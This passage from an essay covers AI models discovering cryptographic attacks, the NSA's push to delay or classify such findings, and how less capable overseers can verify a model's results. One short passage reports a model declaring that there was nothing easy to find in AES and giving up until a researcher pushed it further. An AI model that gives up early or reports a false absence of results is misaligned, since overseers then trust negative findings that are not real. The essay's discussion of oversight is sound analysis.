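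A request in 2026 is easier to enforce than Inman's was. He had to persuade scattered professors whose careers depended on publishing, while the NSA now needs the cooperation of three companies that also want the government's goodwill. Anthropic had learned in June how quickly an export order could take its products off the market. The NSA's interests may also fit the public's better now, because it has to protect American codes from better attacks, whereas in the 1970s it worried largely that foreign targets would get better codes.

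The NSA is still a code-breaking agency, though, and would want a "first look" at new attacks. Soghoian asks whether it already knew of the weaknesses, a question only people with access to classified information can answer. The 1981 plan at least had a committee to hear disputes. Nobody has published an equivalent for the AI companies, and a researcher who thinks the NSA is keeping a finding secret for its own use has nowhere obvious to complain.

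### Whether delay helps

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, objects to slowing the research itself. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories, and that slowing legitimate work at home won't stop adversaries from finding the same things. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that.

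The companies' statement supports her. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately, within months of each other, so a third developer could probably do the same. Outsiders have also rediscovered secret cryptographic results in the past, though more slowly. Clifford Cocks, at the British signals agency GCHQ, secretly worked out the essentials of RSA in 1973, and MIT researchers published the system four years later. IBM and the NSA kept a code-breaking technique secret from 1974 until academics rediscovered it around 1990. That secrecy did less harm because IBM had already designed its cipher to resist the technique.

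The best reply to Goldwasser is that a secret needn't last forever if it lasts until people have made repairs. She accepts much of this, since she supports careful disclosure while defenders assess a finding and respond. How much time they need depends on what they are protecting. Suppose a piece of information must stay secret for *x* years, the switch to new encryption takes *y* years, and an adversary will be able to break the old encryption in *z* years. The last message under the old system goes out after *y* years and has to remain unreadable for *x* more, so it is safe only if

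*x* + *y* < *z*.

The cryptographer Michele Mosca popularized this inequality in planning for quantum computers. Keeping a finding secret may raise *z*, and faster repair lowers *y*. If *z* is one year and a company switches in six months, payment details that matter for three months are safe, but no plausible delay would protect a diplomatic cable that must stay secret for 25 years. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. Delay helps more with signatures, because an attacker who learns to forge software updates in 2028 gains little from devices that stopped accepting the old signatures in 2027.

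This is a good argument for keeping an attack secret for some months, but a weaker one for pausing research, because defenders who stop looking don't know how large *z* is. Intelligence officials want a pause because they fear that China could steal the work, and nobody can steal a result that doesn't exist. That fear is reasonable while companies are largely responsible for their own security. But one of Reuters' sources said the pause delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates hold for cryptography, which nobody has shown, the pause used up about two-thirds of the lead.

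A broad pause would also stop useful checks on the replacements. HAWK looked sound to human experts for two years before a model found the problem. On 30 November Anthropic published theoretical work on the mathematics behind the new standards, and Goldwasser judged that the attack it describes would need quantum resources of "astronomical proportions". Such findings are useful to have before the world's banks move to a new system. The cryptographer Matthew Green argued in July that, with so many new schemes under review, there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking them (quoted in Willison, 2026).

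As worded, the safeguards in the joint statement are better targeted than a general pause because they cover attacks on "widely used" cryptography, which would leave researchers free to test candidates like HAWK. Soghoian told Reuters that the NSA's proposed rules would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." He is probably right over several years, but a partial monopoly could still be useful for six months while repairs are under way.

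### Checking a result nobody on the staff could have found

Cryptography is easier to supervise than most work at which a model exceeds its overseers. The researcher who worked on HAWK didn't need to be able to invent the attack to test it. Anyone can create a key for a weaker version of the scheme, run the code, and see whether it recovers the key. When a model writes a policy memo or ranks research proposals, a less able overseer has no such test and must rely on judgement.

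Checking a cryptographic result can take longer than finding it. Mythos Preview also improved an attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a standard cipher. The full cipher is unaffected, and the attack requires far too much computation to run. The model found the attack in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

A formal proof can help in such cases. The proof-checking program Lean verifies every step, so a reader needn't follow the argument. But as Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the proof is only as useful as the theorem statement, and experts often have to check that the statement means what it should. They still have much less to read than the whole proof.

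These checks can confirm that an attack exists, but not that none does. In its first runs on AES, the model reported that there was nothing easy to find and more or less gave up. A researcher replied that models tend to assume such problems are impossible and need a lot of prompting, and the model later found its attack. If a model finds no weakness in a new encryption standard, that is one more negative result, however good the model is at mathematics.

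Secrecy also makes checking harder, because fewer people are allowed to see the result. If an attack needs little enough computing to run, the NSA could test it by creating a fresh secret key and asking the company to recover it. Success would show that the attack works without the company having to hand over the method. For an attack that would take a data centre a year, somebody outside the company still has to read the mathematics.
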